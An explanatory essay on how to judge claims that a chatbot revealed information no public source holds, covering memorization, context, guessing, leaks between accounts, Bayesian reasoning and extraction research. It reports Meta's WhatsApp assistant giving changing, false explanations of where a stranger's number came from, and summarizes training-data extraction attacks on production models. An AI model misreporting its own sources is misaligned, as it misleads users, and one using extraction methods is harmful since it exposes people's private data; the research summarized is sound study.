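# Judging Claims That an AI Model Revealed Information No Public Source Contains

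## What the claim says and which explanations compete

Chatbot users sometimes report that a chatbot gave them specific, true information that they cannot find published anywhere. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini Flash gave out a Spanish engineer's private mobile number as the WhatsApp contact of an online pharmacy. In late 2025, a user got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its intended character. Gizmodo reported that an Anthropic employee confirmed the recitation was based on a real document from the model's training.

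The engineer's number was real but the statement that it reached a pharmacy was false, whereas the document was more or less what it appeared to be. Someone hearing of either case might still say that the chatbot revealed something it should not have had access to. Deciding what happened in such a case requires some knowledge of how a chatbot produces an answer and a clear list of the ways a true and apparently unpublished statement can appear in one.

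### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a very large set of numbers (its weights) that a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is roughly 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), the token "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the".

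Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The software usually samples, which means it draws the next token at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software can also pick the most probable token every time, in which case the same prompt will generally produce the same output.

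The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a passage has fifty tokens and each has a probability of 0.95, sampling will produce the exact passage about once in thirteen attempts. At 0.5 per token, which is still a confident prediction, this drops to about once in 10^15 attempts. So when a model regularly produces a long passage word for word, something has made the probabilities for that passage very high.

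Lemley and Cooper point out that a model's weights do not hold documents in separate places, and that even the people who build a model typically don't know which pieces of its training data it retains, or where. In general, nobody can open a model and check whether it contains a given phone number, so the evidence has to come from the model's outputs and the circumstances in which it produced them.

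The information in an answer can come from the context as well as from training. The context is everything that reaches the model in a conversation, including the user's messages and files, hidden instructions from the company that runs the product, saved notes from earlier conversations, and search results. Anthropic describes the context window, the text a model can refer back to while answering, as a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data used in training. In retrieval, the product looks up a page or file during the answer and adds its text to the context, where the model can use it as it uses the user's own words. A user who doesn't notice that the product ran a search may well credit the model with what the search engine found.

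### The four premises

Here is an invented case. A user asks a chatbot about a stranger, Ines Halloran, and the answer includes the sentence "Her birthday is 9 November." The user writes to Halloran, who confirms the date. An hour of searching the web turns up nothing. The user concludes that the model revealed information no public source contains, and that conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The output is specific.
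2. The output is true.
3. No public source contains the information.
4. The information came from the model, and not from the user or a search.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. If the answer had been "some time in autumn", it would have fitted about a quarter of all people, so it would not be surprising if it were true. An answer can be entirely false, if the date belongs to some other Halloran, or partly false, as with the engineer's number, which worked but was attributed to the wrong owner.

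The premise that no public source contains the information needs a date and a clear definition of "contains". *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) records that Anthropic published the full text of the Claude document in January 2026, so a search today would find text that a search in December 2025 would have missed. A set of public sources may also imply a fact that none of them states, and the user whose search returned nothing has only looked for a statement.

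The last premise fails if the user mentioned Halloran's party on the ninth some twenty messages earlier and forgot. It concerns what led to the model's answer, and the user may never see much of that, including hidden instructions, saved notes and searches run in the background.

### Six ways to arrive at the same sentence

Suppose Halloran's birthday was in the training data, perhaps in a rowing club newsletter that has since gone offline, and the model reproduces it from there. This is **memorization**. A model has memorized a training text if it gives that specific text a much higher probability than it gives to comparable text it never saw. The comparison is needed because any model that has learned the language can easily predict some sentences, whether or not they were in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) also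 makes it part of the definition that the model saw the text in training, in exact or nearly exact form. Getting a model to output memorized text is called extraction, and it can fail even when the model has memorized the text. The definition doesn't require the training text to be public, and Anthropic's document was not.

The birthday might instead have come from **information in the context**. The user may have uploaded a guest list last week, and the product may have saved a note from it that the model then used. Models are very good at this sort of copying. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 comparable passages from outside it, and it reproduced both kinds at equal rates. So when a model exactly repeats something that was already in the conversation, the repetition is no evidence about what the model learned in training.

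**Recombination** means reaching a true statement by combining or reasoning from public pieces of information, none of which states it. For example, one local news page might mention that Halloran turned forty on the day the new bridge opened, and another might give the opening date as 9 November. If no page gives her birthday, the premise that no public source contains the information is literally true, but anyone with both pages could have worked it out.

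Another explanation is **confabulation**, a specific, fluent statement that nothing in the training data or the context supports. The more common word is hallucination, but it has two meanings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to plausible falsehoods and notes that others apply it to output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The second meaning is more useful here because under the first, a true statement cannot be a hallucination, so a lucky guess would be ruled out by definition. As an example, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

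A **coincidence** is a confabulated or guessed statement that happens to be true. The model may have produced it in the same way as the three wrong dates above. Kalai and colleagues point out that for any one person, 364 possible birthdays are wrong and one is right. A model that guesses will occasionally give the right one, in the same confident tone it uses for the others.

The remaining possibility is a **leak between accounts**, in which a fault in the service passes one customer's data to another. For example, Halloran's employer might have pasted a staff list into the same service a moment before. This is usually the explanation of last resort, but such faults do occur. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, 155 answers that GLM-5.3 gave on Cloudflare's servers between 27 August and 9 September 2026 contained text from other customers' requests.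 The machines that process prompts store intermediate results in a memory area that they overwrite between requests without erasing it first. That area had room for 681,280 tokens, but Cloudflare let customers send prompts of up to 1,048,576 and assumed that the serving software would reject any that were too long for the area with an error. All 155 answers followed prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, which is about 2.4 million characters at Anthropic's rate of 3.5 characters per token, so this fault could not have affected an ordinary chat about a stranger's birthday.

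An earlier fault was in the website's software, not the model. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in a software library had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. When a user's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, data could stay in a shared connection, and the next, unrelated request could pick it up. The website then displayed the wrong person's data, which a user could easily have mistaken for something the chatbot produced.

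Of the six explanations, confabulation (when the guess is wrong) contradicts the premise that the output is true, while leaks and information in the context contradict the premise that it came from the model. Memorization, recombination and coincidence are compatible with all four premises, so a user who has established all four has still not shown that the model had stored the fact.

The well-known argument from verbatim reproduction to memorization seems right for a page of a novel, but it doesn't carry over to Halloran's birthday. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) holds that verbatim reproduction is enough to conclude that a model memorized a text if the input did not contain the text and chance is astronomically unlikely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who says a model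 "is not a magical portal" to some parallel universe, so a large and unique piece of training data that comes out of it must have been inside it. But a birthday is short, so a guess will be right often enough to matter, and a model can also work it out from other facts, which it could hardly do with a page of someone else's prose. Much of what people report is like the birthday: a number, a name, or an idea in a sentence or two.

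### Bayes' rule in odds form

When several explanations fit, the question becomes how far the evidence favours one over another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a form that suits this question. For two rival explanations A and B and a piece of evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B))

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how probable A is compared with B before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true.

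The model gave Halloran's correct birthday, which it may have memorized or guessed. She is an obscure person, so suppose the prior odds of memorization over guessing are 1 to 50 (an invented figure). If the model memorized the date and reliably reproduces it, the probability of a right answer is close to 1. If it guessed, with every day equally likely, the probability is 1/365. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 365, and the posterior odds are about 365 to 50, or 7.3 to 1 in favour of memorization. That is a probability of about 88%, as long as these two explanations are the only two possible.

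The result depends heavily on the prior odds. If they are 1 to 5,000, the same correct date raises the probability of memorization to about 7%. The figure of 365 also assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any date. It may pick some dates more often than others, and a correct answer on one of those is weaker evidence of memorization.

A correct date, however startling, doesn't help distinguish memorization from information in the context. The model would almost certainly give the right date if it had memorized it, and also if the date was in an uploaded guest list, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds don't change. Other evidence can distinguish the two. Suppose the odds of memorization against context are 1 to 4, and the user searches the whole conversation, the files, the saved notes and the search log without finding the date. This is the expected result if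 the model memorized the date. If the date was in the context, the user might still miss it, say one time in twenty. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of memorization. Ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied in this way if the pieces are independent under each explanation. Two searches of the same index with nearly the same words don't meet this condition.

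## What a failed search for a public source shows

The user who asked about Ines Halloran searched the web for an hour, found no page with her birthday, and concluded that no such page exists. Most people who report such a revelation do much the same, though few say exactly where they looked. How strongly a failed search supports their conclusion depends on what they count as public and how often a search like theirs misses a page that exists.

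### Degrees of publicness

A fact can be anywhere between all over the web and never written down:

1. Search engines index a page that states it.
2. A page states it, but search engines skip the page or rank it so low that nobody gets to it.
3. A page stated it once and has since gone offline.
4. A company sells it or licenses it to developers.
5. Users have given it to a company, for instance by typing it into a chatbot.
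6. Nobody ever recorded it.

A web search is good at finding indexed pages, bad at finding buried ones, and unable to find the rest. Training data can come from any source on the list except the last.

Some hard-to-find text is inside images. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images that researchers and companies use to train image models. In a random sample of 12.8 million, software that detects personal details flagged possible addresses in 370,000 captions and in the text inside 1.4 million images. Many of the flags were false, but the images clearly contain a lot of information that the captions don't. After checking documents by hand, they estimated that the whole collection includes at least 136,000 résumés of people with a public online presence. Most of the résumés they confirmed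 gave contact details. Searching the web for a phone number may well not turn up a picture of a résumé that contains it, but a developer can run text recognition over millions of images.

Pages also disappear. *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), found that 38% of the webpages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. Its sample came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's web archive that is also a standard source of training data, so a model may have learned from pages like the ones that vanished.

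The CommonPool audit found that links failed faster. The collection's curators had downloaded every image by March 2023, but 21.4% of the links failed by April 2025. Some of those images were still online. Access was refused in 19% of the failures, and a few of the refused images opened normally when the auditors tried them by hand. The auditors also looked up 1,000 of the failed links in the Wayback Machine, the best-known public archive of old webpages, and it had records for only 21.3% of them.

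Data brokers gather personal information, often about people they have never dealt with, and sell it to other companies. Brokers active in California must report each year what they collect and who receives it, and the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, publishes these details in its *California Data Broker Registry*. According to CalPrivacy, brokers handle data such as dates of birth and home addresses, and this data can reach developers of generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) put the number of registered brokers at more than 500. The privacy group EPIC singled out 33 that had reported dealings with buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The table in EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) shows that nine of the 33, including Moody's, PitchBook and Similarweb,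 also report selling or sharing data with generative AI developers.

So a birthday that is nowhere on the web could still have reached a developer through a broker. But the evidence for this route is weak. The registry doesn't show which records went to which developer, and a developer may buy data for purposes other than training a chatbot. The brokers also write their own entries, and seven of the 33 told EPIC that theirs were wrong about foreign buyers. CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) reminded brokers that they owe a fine for each day an error stays in the registry.

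Users give companies a lot of personal information directly. Contract workers who review conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that people type in their real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Whether such details end up in a model depends on what the company trains on and what it filters out, and outsiders can rarely check either.

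A fact can also move up and down the list. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini let users create a public link to a conversation, and many people who did so in 2025 seem not to have realized that search engines could index it. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 of these conversations that August from search engine indexes and web archives. They judged that about 8% of those they analysed put someone's privacy at risk. After a public outcry, the companies began getting the links removed from search results. A sentence could therefore go from private to indexed to hard to find within a short time, while copies remained in the archives.

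A model cannot have memorized a fact that nobody ever recorded. If nobody recorded what Halloran dreamed last Tuesday, a chatbot that states it correctly has guessed it, worked it out, or picked it up from the conversation. But people can seldom know that a fact was never recorded. Halloran may not remember what she told the rowing club, and someone there may have written it down.

### Four phone numbers

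In March 2026, Google's Gemini gave out the phone number of Daniel Abraham, a software developer in Israel, and strangers began contacting him for customer service. Eileen Guo reported the case in MIT Technology Review that May. Abraham's number had appeared online once, in a 2015 post. That was enough to make it public, though it doesn't prove that Gemini got the number from there. If the post had gone offline before anyone looked for it, the case would now appear to have no public source, even though Gemini's answer would have been the same.

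Guo also wrote about a chatbot that produced Yael Eiger's phone number. Eiger had shared the number for a workshop, and it was still online, but so deep in the search results that hardly anyone would have found it. She is a doctoral student who studies how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). A search for a person's name can miss a page like this, because search engines rank pages by how relevant they seem to the query, and a page that mentions someone only in passing won't rank high for their name. Someone who already has the number does better to search for the number itself, in each format people might write it in.

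James Gray's case is better documented. In June 2025 Barry Smethurst was waiting for a train and asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for the phone number of the rail company TransPennine Express. The Guardian's *‘It’s terrifying’: WhatsApp AI helper mistakenly shares user’s number* (2025) reports that it sent him the mobile number of Gray, a property executive 170 miles away who had nothing to do with trains. When Smethurst asked where the number had come from, the assistant's explanation kept changing. It first said it had generated the number "based on patterns", then that the number was "fictional" and not "associated with anyone". When Smethurst objected, it said the number might have been "mistakenly pulled from a database". When he asked which database, it said there was none and that it had made up digits in the format of a UK mobile number.

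These statements can't all be true, and the one about the number belonging to nobody is false. Models' accounts of their own sources are generally unreliable, so the remark about a database is no evidence that there was one. Still, that remark worried Smethurst most, and he told the Guardian that a made-up number would have been "more acceptable".

Gray's number was on his company's website. Meta pointed out that it was public and shared its first five digits with the real helpline, and said that it does not train its AI on private conversations or on the numbers people register with WhatsApp. Even without Meta's statements, the website is evidence that the number came from web text. If the assistant had invented the digits, they would have belonged to an arbitrary subscriber or to nobody, and most people's mobile numbers are not on a company website. Suppose that one in twenty is (an invented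 figure). The number would then be twenty times more likely to be on a website if the assistant got it from web text than if it made it up. The same ratio counts against the suspicion that the number came from WhatsApp's list of users, since most of those numbers aren't on websites either.

The five shared digits suggest that the model may have started the real helpline number correctly and then continued with the digits that followed the same opening on Gray's page. This would explain both facts that Meta gave, but nobody has confirmed it.

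The fourth number belongs to Rob Price, a reporter at Business Insider. Strangers added him to a WhatsApp group and asked him questions in Spanish. They had saved his number as "Meta AI" after Meta's chatbot told them the number was its own, as Futurism recounts from Price's article. No search for a public source was needed, because about 300 of his stories that mentioned Facebook also gave the number so that readers could send him tips.

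It is still unclear how the number got from the stories to the chatbot. Price suspects that Meta trained on them, and a company spokesperson agreed that this was possible. Three hundred texts that mention Facebook and contain the same phone number could lead a model to connect the two. Business Insider's owner, Axel Springer, licenses its content to OpenAI and has no such deal with Meta, but this is weak evidence against Price's theory because crawlers can collect pages without a licence and other sites can copy them. Price never got the chatbot to give him the number himself, and the messages stopped after he contacted Meta. If Meta changed something in response, the change may have removed the best evidence of what went wrong.

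### What a failed search does to the odds

The four cases had a happy outcome for the investigator, in that a public source turned up. For the many reports where none does, Bayes' rule gives the value of the failed search. Compare two hypotheses: that a page stating the fact was in the training data, and that no such page was. Let m be the miss rate, which is the probability that the search fails even though the page was in the training data. If there was no page, the search can be expected to fail, so

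P(page | failed search) / P(no page | failed search) = (P(page) / P(no page)) × m

If the search misses half of the pages that entered the training data, m is 0.5, and a failed search doubles the odds against such a page. Even odds become 2 to 1 against, which is a one in three probability that the page exists. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour become 2 to 1 in favour. A search has to find nine out of ten of the pages that entered the training data before its failure multiplies the odds against by ten.

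Halloran's correct birthday gave odds of 7.3 to 1 for memorization over guessing, on the invented prior of 1 to 50. If the miss rate is one half, the user's hour of searching without finding a source lowers the odds to about 3.7 to 1 and the probability of memorization from 88% to 78%. This weakens the case for memorization noticeably but doesn't refute it. If the model learned the date from a broker's file or another customer's conversation, the search was bound to miss it, so the miss rate for those sources is 1 and the odds don't change.

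Even a thorough search can't find pages that have been deleted. Chapekis and colleagues found that 38% of pages from 2013 were no longer online in 2023, so a search that year would have missed them even if it found everything still online. If a fact could have appeared only on a single page from 2013, a failed search in 2023 therefore multiplies the odds that no such page existed by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

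Also searching the Wayback Machine would help a little. If it holds 21.3% of the vanished pages, as Hong and colleagues found for their image links, the miss rate falls to about 30% and the factor rises to 3.3. These figures are rough because images and pages may be archived at different rates, and they assume the searcher already knows the address to look up.

For the same reason, a second search usually adds much less than the first. Suppose a search misses half of the relevant pages because 40% are gone and 10% are buried. A better search that finds every buried page still misses the 40%. Together, the two failures multiply the odds by 2.5, but treating them as independent would wrongly multiply the odds by 5.

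The user can measure part of the miss rate. They could ask friends for a dozen facts of the same kind that appear on obscure live pages, such as birthdays in club newsletters, and spend as much effort looking for each as they spent on the original search. If they find three, the search misses about three quarters of such pages, and that estimate leaves out deleted pages. For a few models, developers have released the training text in searchable form, and a failed search there is much stronger evidence that the model did not get the information from a public source.

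Timing also matters when a search succeeds, because a page can only have been the source if it was online before the answer. The model can only have memorized the page if it was online before the developer finished collecting the training data. Suppose the user posts a screenshot of the answer about Halloran on Monday and it goes viral. By Friday, a search for her name and "9 November" will find the screenshot, dozens of reposts, and perhaps a people-finder page that copied the date from one of them. All of these appeared after the answer, so none was the source.

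Repeating the question to the chatbot has the same problem. If the product searches the web, it can find the viral post and give the date more confidently than before, and someone who doesn't know it searched will take this as confirmation. Publicity can also remove sources. After the outcry over shared conversations, for example, a search could miss a conversation that it would have found a month earlier.

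### Information that came in through the conversation

Even a thorough web search can't show whether the information came from the model's context, where it can enter in several ways without the user noticing.

Live web search is probably the most common way for a chatbot to obtain information it hasn't memorized. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Gizmodo's Matt Novak (2026) describes asking several chatbots for his own phone number. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused, but ChatGPT gave him a number that had been his for many years, along with an old address. Both were in a PDF of a records request he had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. He describes ChatGPT as running a search and thinks it took them from that PDF. If he is right, the model needn't have memorized either.

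Few people looking for Novak's number would open an old records request. A chatbot with a search tool can run several queries and read each document to the end in seconds, so it can find public information that the user's own search missed. One test is to ask again in a fresh conversation with web search switched off. If the model still gives the number, it didn't need the search tool to produce it. If it doesn't, search becomes the better explanation, although one failure could also be chance variation in sampling. The test is unnecessary if the only page with the fact went online after the model's training data ended, because the model must then have got the fact through the context.

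Saved memories are harder to notice, because the user may have supplied the fact weeks ago in a conversation about something else. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that 60% of the private details in longer conversations came in the final quarter, so someone checking whether they mentioned Halloran's party should read their old conversations to the end. They should also look through the product's list of saved notes. In a temporary chat or a new account, the model doesn't have those notes.

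Some products also give the model the user's approximate location, which they estimate from the internet connection. A user who has never said where they live can then feel watched when the model recommends a bakery two streets away. The bakery is on public maps, and the detail that seems private, the user's town, came from the connection.

Files can contain hidden information. Cameras and phones write tags into a picture that aren't visible when it is opened, often including the time and sometimes the place. In a sample of 5,000 web images with location tags, Hong and colleagues found exact coordinates in 28.6%, and about 6% of those also had a person's full name in the tags. Suppose the user once uploaded a photo of Halloran blowing out her birthday candles. If the product passes the tags to the model, or the model can open the file with a program, the model can read the date of her birthday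 from the tags, even though the picture doesn't show it and the user never typed it.

A user's question can also give away the answer. In 2024 a man found an apparent Facebook support number through Google, pasted it into Meta's chatbot and asked whether it was a Facebook helpline. The chatbot said it was and added that Meta itself lists the number, but the number belonged to a scammer. Willison (2024) calls the confirmation a total hallucination. If the number had been genuine, the man would have received the same answer and might have concluded that the model knew Facebook's phone numbers. Novak's question to Gemini was a better test. He typed in a number he gives out freely and asked whose it was, and Gemini named him. Because his question didn't contain his name, the correct answer was evidence that Gemini had got it from somewhere else.

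Questioners can supply an answer without realizing it, and the classic example is the case of a horse called Clever Hans. Hans lived in Berlin in the early 1900s, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse arithmetic. When someone set Hans a sum, he tapped out the result with his hoof and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that Hans was watching the questioner's movements. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly as the tapping began and straightened up a little when it reached the right number, which was when Hans stopped. He failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see anyone who did.

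A user's messages can give a chatbot hints, even though it can't see the user's head move. A user who already knows Halloran's birthday might ask whether it's in the autumn, reply "no, later" to a guess of October, and be amazed when the model arrives at 9 November. Each such reply can rule out half of the remaining dates, so nine can be enough to narrow 365 days to one. The user is also likely to continue after a wrong date and stop at the right one, so the end of the conversation looks much more impressive than the whole. Pfungst's remedy works here too. Someone who doesn't know the answer should ask the question, using open wording and an account with no history.

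### Leaks between accounts

Faults that pass one customer's data to another usually leave a different kind of trace. The bug that led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in March 2023 could show a user another subscriber's name, email address and payment address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their credit card. Some of this appeared on the account page, and some in confirmation emails sent to the wrong people. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's chat history if both users were active at about the same time.

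In most cases the misdirected data caused an error message. It looked normal only when it happened to be the type of data the website expected, and the bug could not select details to match a user's question. This is a strong reason to doubt that such a leak explains the answer about Halloran's birthday. The user asked about Halloran and got an answer about Halloran, which would hardly ever happen with a bug that returns data from whatever another customer was doing at that moment.

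Other flaws expose private data only if someone exploits them on purpose, so an ordinary user wouldn't stumble on it. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* describes one found by the researcher Sandeep Hodkasia. Meta's system numbered each prompt that a user edited, and Hodkasia could reach other people's private prompts by changing the number.

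A report from January 2024 looked more like a true leak, and it remains in dispute. Chase Whiteside returned to ChatGPT after using it to find names for colours, and his chat history contained conversations he had never had. Ars Technica broke the story, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT appears to have leaked private conversations* (2024) lists some of their contents: login details from a support system for a pharmacy's prescription portal, the name of a presentation, and details of an unpublished research proposal. The proposal is the kind of material people mean by information no public source contains.

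OpenAI said that somebody had stolen Whiteside's login details and used his account. If so, the conversations were in his history because the intruder had held them there, and ChatGPT had not shown him anyone else's history. Whiteside didn't believe that anyone had broken into his account. The support tickets in the pharmacy conversation were dated 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Futurism wondered whether they came from training data. The dates are weak evidence for that, since anyone can paste an old ticket into a new conversation.

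Both explanations account for the strange text in the chat history without the model having memorized it. They differ on who was logged in. A record of recent logins would have helped greatly to settle that, but ChatGPT did not offer its users one at the time.

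## Memorized training data: what extraction experiments have found

If the training data included a rowing club newsletter that gave Halloran's birthday, the chatbot may have memorized the date. But models retain only a small part of their training text word for word. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much they retain and how easily it can be extracted. Much of this work uses models with published training data, because anyone can search that data for a passage the model produces.

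### How a text becomes retrievable

During training, the model predicts each token in a passage, and software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Most of what a model learns this way, such as grammar or the usual wording of a weather report, applies to many texts. But the adjustments also make that exact passage more probable, and if they raise the probability of every token in it far enough, the model can reproduce the whole passage from its opening words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* notes that nobody fully understands why models memorize some texts and not others.

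Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model can memorize some of its training text even if, on average, it predicts that text hardly any better than new text. Many people had taken this small average difference as a sign that large models memorize very little. The researchers studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web, and whose error on training text was only about 10% lower than on new text. From 600,000 samples of its output, they selected 1,800 that looked memorized. They checked these with web searches and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data, and confirmed that 604 were memorized. Contact details appeared in 32 of the 604, and in half of those 32 samples they belonged to private individuals.

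The researchers also list nine random strings of characters that GPT-2 reproduced although each was in only one training document. The longest has 87 characters, and nobody could guess such a string, so a model can clearly memorize something from a single document. But each string appeared between 10 and 311 times within its document, and OpenAI's training run went through the collection about 12 times, so even the rarest string came up about 120 times during training. These examples therefore don't show that a single mention is enough, and a newsletter that gives Halloran's birthday once is a much weaker case.

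Some of the text GPT-2 had memorized was no longer on the live web, and the researchers could recognize it only because Google still had a cached copy. GPT-2 also combined unrelated pieces of memorized text. One output described a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. So a real name or number can come from memorized text even when the statement around it is false, as may have happened with the Spanish engineer's phone number.

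In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different training passages from ChatGPT for $200 in fees, the longest over 4,000 characters. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they tested for it. These outputs came from a deliberate attack, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary answers contain such information. Without the attack, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's tokens belonged to 50-token passages that the researchers found in a nine-terabyte collection of mostly web text.

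### Repetition, model size and the lead-in

A model is more likely to reproduce a passage from its training data if the passage occurs often in that data, if the model is large, and if the context already contains the text that leads up to the passage. Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured all three effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), using GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave each model the beginnings of training passages and counted how often it reproduced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly.

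The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but their success rate rose steadily with the number of copies. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. Greater skill at predicting text in general can't explain this, because a GPT-2 model that had not trained on the Pile completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

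The largest GPT-Neo model, which has 6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), completed 33% of the passages when given a lead-in of 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. These rates are high because the researchers chose many passages that appear more than once in the training data. They estimated that the model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

The GPT-2 experiment gives some idea of how many times text must appear in the training data before a model can reproduce it. One training document contained a list of web links, some repeated many times. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times but failed on those listed as appearing 17 times or fewer. The smallest, with about a twelfth as many parameters, reproduced none of them. The threshold will differ between models, and GPT-2 is tiny by current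 standards.

The lead-in can greatly affect how much memorized text a model reproduces. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with the first 25 digits of pi. When the lead-in also said that the number was pi, GPT-2 got 799 digits right. The model had memorized the digits in both cases, but the number alone was a poor cue.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's birthday usually provides a poor cue too. The question "When is Ines Halloran's birthday?" probably doesn't resemble the paragraph in the newsletter, and the user can't quote that paragraph without having seen it. This makes the model less likely to answer an ordinary question with a date from one obscure page. A poor cue matters less for a fact that many pages state in different wordings, since some of them will probably resemble the question.

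### Email addresses and phone numbers

Most reports of revealed information concern something much shorter than 50 tokens. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested three kinds of short personal detail: email addresses, phone numbers, and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They wrote software to find these details in the Pile, checked a sample of the results by hand, and kept the 483 that were genuine. They then gave each of six Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail.

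The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the 483 details exactly. The smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced about 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but only 3% of the phone numbers without a country code and 5% of those with one. The published percentages work out to six of 142 phone numbers, so the phone number rate is rough. It also showed no clear rise with model size.

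The figure for email addresses may overstate memorization. If the lead-in names a person and their employer, a model can sometimes guess the address from the usual pattern of first name, surname and company domain. The lead-in may also contain the address already, so the model could copy it. Phone numbers are harder to guess, except for parts such as the area code, which the models got right about five times as often as the whole number. A wrong number can therefore still look convincingly local.

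These rates are hard to apply to commercial chatbots. Commercial chatbots generally run on far larger models, which should raise the rates. But some developers remove personal details from the training data, companies train chatbots to decline certain requests, and an ordinary question doesn't include 80 tokens of the original page. For a phone number known to be in the training data, 4% is at best a rough starting point.

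Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, also found that memorization is uncommon. They trained small models on medical sentences in English, Spanish, French and Italian, and compared models that had a particular text in their training data with models that didn't. Including the text made almost no difference in most cases, though in English and Italian 5% to 8% of texts had a measurable effect. The researchers attribute the differences between languages to grammar and vocabulary, but the cause might instead be that they started from a different model for each language.

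### Whole books

Models can memorize passages much longer than a phone number. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covers 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers moved through each book in small steps, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

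By this measure, most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost completely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from experiments on four commercial models in 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Harry Potter was also an unusually favourable case. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known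 to have memorized.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant book study for someone who has searched the web and found nothing. The researchers recovered long passages of 81 copyrighted books from language models, then looked for them in two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the passages were in neither collection, as were 90% of those longer than 150 words. Nearly all of the books are in known collections of pirated books, so the models had probably trained on complete copies. A user who got such a passage from a chatbot might find no webpage that contains it, even though it is in a published book.

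The same study shows that an ordinary user might see very little of the text a model has memorized. In its normal form, OpenAI's GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 books. Under other conditions it reproduced most of the text of some of them, so the normal model already contained that text.

### When nobody is trying to extract anything

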